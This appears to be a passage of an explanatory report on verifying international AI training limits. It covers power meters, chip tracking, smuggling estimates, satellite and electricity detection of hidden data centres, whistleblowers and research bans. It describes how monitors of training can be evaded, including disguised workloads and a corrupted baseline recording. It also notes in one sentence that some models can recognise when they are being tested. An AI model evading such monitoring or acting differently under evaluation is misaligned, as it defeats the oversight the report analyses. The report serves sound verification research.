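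The researchers then tested eight ways of hiding a run. Only one seriously weakened the detector, and they tried two versions of it:

| Operator's behaviour | Detected in a five-minute reading | Detected within a day | Extra computing to reach the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | At least 96% | Not tested | None |
| First version of the evasion | 45% | 100% | 267% |
| Second version of the evasion | 27% | 87% | 93% |

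If 1% of five-minute readings gave false alarms, an honest facility would have about three a day. For the one-day figures, the researchers therefore combined the readings in a stricter test, meant to flag no more than one honest facility in a thousand. Watching for longer than a day would add little against the second version, because 25 of the 26 simulated runs that escaped detection showed too faint a rhythm for the test ever to catch.

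The extra computing may matter as much as the detection rate. An operator using the second version would need nearly two months for a run that should take one, giving inspectors nearly twice as long to notice. But the researchers measured this overhead on a very small language model, and better tuning lowered it from 93% to 81%. The overhead could be quite different for a leading model.

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their meter detects a rhythm, not training itself. Some legitimate inference has a similar rhythm, so an honest operator could come under suspicion. If the agreement allowed small training runs at the site, the meter would detect those too, but could not by itself show whether any exceeded the limit. The researchers also did not test some evasion methods. Their results justify trying the meter at a real data centre, but no government should rely on it before such a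 trial.

### What the meter cannot measure

Power readings are much less useful for estimating how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could go unnoticed even with a perfect meter. The energy needed per operation varies, and the operator controls much of that variation. From measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, they concluded that, in the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) They also found that an operator could hide at least 41%.

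Inspectors could reduce the limit to 5.9% with extra help, such as permission to re-run the declared work under known conditions. That is still about thirty times the 0.2% assumed earlier for uranium at a Saudi enrichment plant. Applied to 20,000 H100 chips, a 5.9% limit would leave room for a run of 10^25 operations in about 100 days.

Sensors on individual chips give a clearer signal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 to record 17 models during training and inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the resulting classifier identified training with 97% accuracy in kinds of model it was not trained on. When the workload was disguised in one particular way, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but adding a second test raised it to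 at least 98%.

In his own experiment, on the same type of chip, Kimpson instead trained software to recognise the permitted work and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and in a day of continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine the signals before acting on them.

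His method also depends on an honest initial recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. IAEA inspectors face a similar problem with a state's first declaration, which is why they spent so long examining South Africa's old production records.

### Computing and models that inspectors would not see

Under a training limit, inspectors would have to show that declared computing complies with the rules and that no party has left out any large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates these two tasks much as nuclear safeguards separate correctness from completeness. The checks described so far can show that declared computing complies, and can reveal unreported work inside a known data centre, but they cannot rule out data centres that inspectors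 don't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes hidden computing from its scope.

The simplest way to evade inspection would be to buy chips through intermediaries and install them in an undeclared data centre. Evidence that this is feasible comes from US limits on chip exports to China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, is under US criminal investigation for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, and Nvidia describes the diversion that authorities and journalists have found so far as insignificant. The allegation remains unproven, and investigators might have missed other cases.

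*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about the large clusters but perhaps not about small secret ones. Aarne and Petrie think small amounts of unregistered computing would probably not stop an agreement from controlling the most powerful models. Whether they are right depends on the agreement's ceiling on computing operations. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100 chips would take about two months to reach 10^25 operations, but 16 years to reach 10^27.

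A party can also rent computing abroad. Some Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying their own, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. On 17 November 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had trained models, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Inspectors in China would miss this training. The gap would shrink as more countries joined the agreement, because inspectors might then see training in places such as Malaysia.

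Even then, inspectors would need to know who was renting the chips. Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chip-hours each customer uses, and Ansari rates these as ready for use in monitoring. But each company sees only its own customers, so a buyer could divide a large job among several companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection of chips as an established method and audits of rented capacity as a novel one.

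Spreading training over many small sites would get around any rule that exempted small data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites could perform 10^26 operations in about a month if the slower connections between them did not reduce efficiency, or in two months at half that efficiency. This is a forecast about a technique that is still improving. Scher and Thiergart cite no case in which anyone evaded inspection this way, but they expect violators to try it if an agreement made large sites too risky. Inspectors could respond by covering small data centres as well, which would require many more visits.

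The remaining three channels need little or no forbidden training, because a party can use a model that someone else trained. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that these models are about four months behind the best closed ones in ability. A government that had trained nothing could therefore obtain roughly what the leading companies had a few months earlier. If an agreement stopped further large training runs everywhere, no stronger open models would appear, but nobody could recall the copies already in circulation.

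Weights can also be stolen. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Aarne and Petrie say that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model from a protected system, whereas a secret training run would need a great many chips. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Security may have improved since then, and these estimates of vulnerability do not show that anyone has stolen a leading model.

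Finally, a developer can train a model on another model's answers, which Ansari lists among the ways to get round a limit on training. This is called distillation. In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori and colleagues at Stanford University collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a smaller model in three hours on eight chips. The smaller model behaved much like the original in simple tests. But the researchers had started with a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense, so distillation had not replaced the large training run. Inspectors at the data centre running the original model would see only a customer sending it many questions.

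### How well the nuclear comparison holds

A chip corresponds roughly to a centrifuge, the number of operations to separative work, and the finished weights to enriched uranium. The comparison is strongest between chips and centrifuges and weakest between weights and uranium.

Chips are easier to control at the source than most nuclear equipment. Belfield counted between one and three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, against 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. If the few makers of advanced chips reported every sale, inspectors could compare the total with what each country declared. The IAEA never had a comparable record of the world's centrifuges, and Khan's network would have been much harder to run if it had. Ansari warns that this advantage is shrinking as other countries develop their own chip industries, while the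 most useful monitoring hardware is still years away.

The comparison does not hold for model weights, which can be copied without anything going missing, like the centrifuge designs that Khan took. No inventory check at the data centre would therefore reveal the theft. A buyer of stolen uranium also has a limited supply, but one stolen model can run in as many places as have the chips for it.

Computing also leaves no isotopic trace like the uranium particles at Kalaye Electric. An ordinary chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same today as one that forecast the weather, unless its use was securely logged. Inspectors can detect training from its power use only while it is happening, unless a meter was already recording it. Large clusters are conspicuous while they run, since 5,000 chips can draw 3.5 megawatts, nearly sixty times as much as the small centrifuge plant described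 earlier.

Possessing AI chips is a poor warning sign because banks, hospitals, universities and search companies all have good reasons to use them. By contrast, few countries have a peaceful need for weapon-grade uranium, so a hidden store of it is very suspicious. Inspectors who discovered 5,000 unreported chips would have found a breach of the reporting rules, but they would still have to work out whether anyone had used the chips for forbidden training. Because so many businesses use these chips, inspectors would also have to enter far more commercial buildings than nuclear inspectors do, and the owners of those buildings have secrets to protect.

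A limit on training operations also becomes outdated as researchers find more efficient ways to train, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kilograms, as it was in 1981, because it depends on physics. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want an expert panel to revise the limit. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10^25 operations would, after three years, produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10^25 when the limit was set. Inspectors could then correctly report that everyone had stayed below the limit, even though models had become as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

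### Evaluators inside the companies

People who work at a data centre or an AI company every day can notice things that a meter does not record. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Depending on their access, such evaluators could see which models the company was training and ask staff about work missing from the records. They might also notice if a team kept sending jobs to a data centre nobody could identify, much as an inspector might once have noticed chemists leaving a reactor for an unknown institute.

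This could be a real improvement on occasional visits. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or discreet those people are. A company can also withdraw a voluntary invitation or decide which meetings the evaluators attend.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies that admit them. A clean report on Anthropic would be no evidence about a company that refused evaluators or an undisclosed government laboratory. The companies that volunteer first may also have the least to hide.

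## How could undeclared AI computing be found?

Governments could find a large undeclared data centre by counting chips as they leave the factory, by spotting its cooling equipment in satellite images, or by hearing about it from someone who works there. Small ones are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the practical lower limit for detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is trying to hide them. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip that does twice as many operations a second counts as two.

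The methods also differ in what they require from states. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten of them on this basis. A government can study satellite images without anyone's permission, but inspectors need permission to enter a building, and chips will report their location only if their makers follow common rules.

### Counting chips from the factory

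Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these plants could record each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for data centres, partly because many small sites might one day train a model together.

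Chips are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can number each one. The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. An error of 0.2%, the figure assumed earlier for a uranium plant, would amount to 40,000 of them. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000, the count would have to be accurate to 0.05%. No one can measure gas in a pipe that accurately over a year, but a chip factory can keep an exact list of what it ships.

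There is no such list for the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would require governments to locate them. New chips may soon outnumber the old ones, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, because the United States and China would each assume that the other had not declared all its chips.

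The count would have to include China's own factories. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, and China would have to accept this rule for its own plants.

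Inspectors could also estimate a chip's location remotely. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from that server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could send false replies from elsewhere. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and inspectors would then know it had stopped replying but not where it was. Current chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

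### What a count of 20 million can show

*How to Catch a GPU* uses estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* to work out how many chips might be hidden. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper estimates that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

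These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million. The share it gives for Chinese companies, just over 5%, also matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips is different, since one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents and an older Nvidia A100 counts as about a third of one. H100-equivalents are the better unit for judging what a hidden cluster could do.

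If a million H100s were unaccounted for, the largest hidden cluster could contain at most a million. That limit is loose, because a million H100s would finish a training run of 10^27 operations in a month at the speed assumed earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's main AI laboratory used about that much computing in December 2025. A single site of that size would need about a gigawatt of power and would be very hard to hide, so ten sites of 100,000 H100s, or a hundred of 10,000, are a more realistic worry.

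Even this limit may be too low, because nobody followed the "traced" chips individually. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among them. If 1% of the 15.7 million were not with their supposed owners, that would be 157,000.

Knowing who owns the chips also does not show where they are. Epoch AI has identified data centres that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. A company or its government could move some of its own chips to an undeclared building without changing the ownership figures. Those figures stop at the end of 2025, and companies have bought many more chips since.

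An error in the data could also have inflated the remainder. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April the category for other owners was about a million H100-equivalents too high. If the count in *How to Catch a GPU* predates the correction, the 3.36 million should be about 2.4 million. The error was as large as the entire amount that the paper leaves unaccounted for, so that amount is best treated as a rough guess.

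### Sellers' records and smuggled chips

Chipmakers and server manufacturers know more than outside analysts because they know what they sold and can sometimes check where it went. Nvidia checked the sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. This kind of accounting should expose a gap of 50,000 chips, and Nvidia could measure this one because its staff got into the buildings. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI allows that possibly none of the missing chips reached China.

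Inspectors can also check customs figures, without the suspected country's help if its trading partners publish their own. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and many servers contain no AI chips. If the whole difference were AI servers, at the prices alleged in the largest American smuggling prosecution, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

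Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. The researchers discounted these for false claims and failed deliveries, then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion becomes public. They based that fraction partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, was somewhat higher. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both calculations depend on guesses about undetected smuggling, and undetected nuclear programmes pose the same problem.

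On the central estimate, the smuggled chips would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips are probably scattered, because reporters found dozens of dealers, many selling small batches. An agreement might also make smuggling harder, because selling these chips is legal inside China, and a Chinese government that had signed a treaty could ban it. But if that government were itself hiding a cluster, it would be buying from the smugglers and would have little reason to stop them.

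### What a data centre looks like from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat, a third as much as a reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

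At a tenth of that size, the operator can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Infrared images add little, because a factory or cold store gives off heat too. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, if the country lets them fly over it.

The evidence for the 10,000 limit comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that. The paper acknowledges that it relies on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

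Electricity records can help find data centres that images don't identify. Chips run day and night, so a data centre draws nearly constant power, while an office uses much less at night. But a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine could also draw a steady 10 megawatts, and at 100 kilowatts the candidates include a large share of all commercial customers. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation, and an operator with its own generators would not appear in the records. Electricity data are most useful in combination with images, because a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small town is suspicious.

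The table gives the paper's findings on clusters of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | If nobody hides it | If the operator hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
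| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | about 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

Better chips will probably make these figures worse, because satellites detect cooling rather than computing. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts for 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million two years later. Power per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 9,000 in 2025.

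### Visiting suspect sites and asking people

An inspector who enters the right building can find a cluster of any size, so the hard part is choosing the building. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though this probably misses some in China. Inspectors could visit all 1,325 in a year at four a day. Visiting the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts in a year might require more than 80 visits a day, and the inspectors' list would not include secret ones.

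*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests borrowing a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used this power, and the IAEA has hardly ever used special inspections. Governments may hesitate to accuse another country when the suspected site could turn out to be a warehouse. The paper also proposes having an international judge approve each search. That would make a request less of a personal accusation, but the government making it would still need evidence.

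Employees could supply that evidence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same paper suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, with asylum for the informant's family. If n people know about a project and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

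1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With ten people it is 10%, so a small project is harder to expose in this way too.

The formula overestimates the chance of exposure in a police state. Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme employed about 27,000 people by 1991. If each had even a 0.1% chance of reporting it, exposure would have been practically certain, yet foreign governments understood the programme only after Iraq had lost a war. The employees' decisions were not independent, because they all feared the same government. Inspectors who interview staff face the same problem. Polygraph tests are a poor solution because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires its own employees to take them.

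### How a cluster can shrink out of sight

More efficient training, which makes a fixed limit on operations outdated, also shrinks the cluster that a violator has to hide. If a capability needs N₀ H100-equivalents today and efficiency improves r-fold each year, then after t years it needs

N = N₀ / r^t

Suppose that a dangerous capability now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a fixed number of months.

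| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |

After two years at the slower, threefold rate, the cluster is barely large enough for satellites to find. At the faster, sixfold rate, it is by then so small that its cooling looks much like a supermarket's. It falls below the 10,000 mark after 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. If chips also continued to need less power at the pace of OpenAI's fleet, the cluster would drop below the 10-megawatt limit sooner, after roughly 20 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

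The threefold rate is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, and the sixfold rate shows what a faster decline would mean. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found rates that were higher than those in earlier research but broadly consistent with them. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, the study combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. A single scale hides differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall level predicted, and worse on one involving images. The computing needed for a particular dangerous skill could therefore fall much faster or slower than the average.

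Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would reduce the 100,000 in the example to about 14,000 at once, and inspectors might not hear of it.

An agreement could respond by lowering its ceiling on training, but inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s could complete in about a month. It would also require monitoring of clusters larger than about 16 H100s. Satellites are almost useless at that scale, so the treaty would depend on chip records and informants. Two other proposals listed in *How to Catch a GPU* set the ceiling at 10^27, which permits far more capable models. That ceiling is far easier to enforce,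 because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight years to reach it.

### Checking limits on research

If better methods shrink the cluster needed, an agreement might also have to restrict the research that produces them. That research can be very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 operations. Eight H100s fit in one server and could do that much work in four days.

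Three things could help inspectors find undeclared AI computing. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Few people can do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. A secret team would also want to use its discoveries to train a large model, and the biggest clusters would be under inspection.

The paper lists 28 measures based on these weak points. Eight target secret projects, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, intelligence work and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal laboratory. Others apply to known AI companies, which might have full-time auditors, register their research plans in advance and let software check their code for forbidden work. Permanent auditors have a precedent in the resident inspectors that the United States has had at its nuclear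 power plants since 1978. Automated code checks are less proven, since inspectors would have to be sure that the software checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

One of the more promising measures is to review every large training run for methods that were not known when the agreement began. A secret team could still make discoveries, but it could not use them on monitored chips without risking exposure. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvement. If computing and research were both restricted, a model that suddenly did much better would suggest that someone had broken the rules. Ho and colleagues report that their scale can detect rapid accelerations in progress, which might help. But inspectors cannot test a model that its developer keeps secret, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

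A ban could be worthwhile even if people evaded it. The paper speculatively estimates that outlawing this research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If efficiency gains slowed to a tenth of their present pace, the cluster in the example would take 21 years to shrink from 100,000 to 10,000. If they slowed only by half, it would take about four years. Four years may be the more accurate figure, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI systems may do more of the work. Informants would also become scarcer if AI systems replaced human researchers, who can be encouraged to inform by offers of asylum for their families.

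These restrictions would have serious drawbacks. The paper acknowledges that governments could use them to monitor scientists for political reasons or to suppress legitimate work. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but defend this one as the only way to stop better methods from undoing the limits on computing.

### Whether overlapping methods are enough

Optimists expect to need more than one method to find everything. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, and believe that each, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The human layers matter most for a hidden data centre, because inspectors cannot monitor chips they have not found. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information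 as less robust supplements.

Few of these methods have been tried on undeclared AI computing.

| Method | What the suspected country must allow | Smallest cluster it could find | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Inspectors in any chip factories it has | A few chips | Proposal; analysts have only estimated ownership |
| Location reports from chips | Owners to keep chips connected | One chip | Proposal; needs more secure chips |
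| Sellers' records and trade data | Nothing, if sellers and trading partners help | Depends on the shipment | Investigators use them to enforce export controls |
| Satellite images | Nothing | About 10,000 | Public searches and one small software test |
| Electricity records | Access to power companies' data | About 10,000, with other evidence | Proposal |
| Inspection of suspect sites | Entry at short notice | Any size, in the right building | A treaty right for chemical weapons that no state has used |
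| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff to speak without fear | Depends on how many people know | Rewards are established for financial crime |

Overlapping detection methods are useful partly because together they are more likely to expose a project than any one of them alone. If five methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a project and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 83%. Many governments would not take that risk, particularly if discovery meant sanctions or an attack on the site.

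But the methods can fail together. Suppose that half of the states that might cheat are careless about secrecy, giving each method a 55% chance against them, and half are very careful, giving each method a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, but the overall chance of exposure falls to 60%. Against the careful states it is only 23%, and a state that plans to break an agreement on this scale is likely to be careful. It can control its power companies, refuse overflights, frighten its employees and put chips underground, all at the same time.

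The case for overlap is persuasive for clusters near 100,000 H100-equivalents, where a state would have to hide a large purchase, 100 megawatts of power and a sizeable workforce. Below 10,000, the case depends almost entirely on chip records and informants. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that governments could probably enforce a pause in AI development as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and note that deliberate hiding may raise that number. Their paper *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000, so 100,000 is the safer figure to plan around when the suspect is a government.

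Lack of political agreement may prevent detection before technical limits do. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and most of the measures that would find small clusters need both countries' help. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that governments with enough political will could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Some steps need much less agreement, such as chipmakers keeping a full record of new chips, which they could start now, before any treaty exists. The record would be much more useful if it began before any government built a large secret data centre, and Scher and colleagues think that probably none has been built yet.
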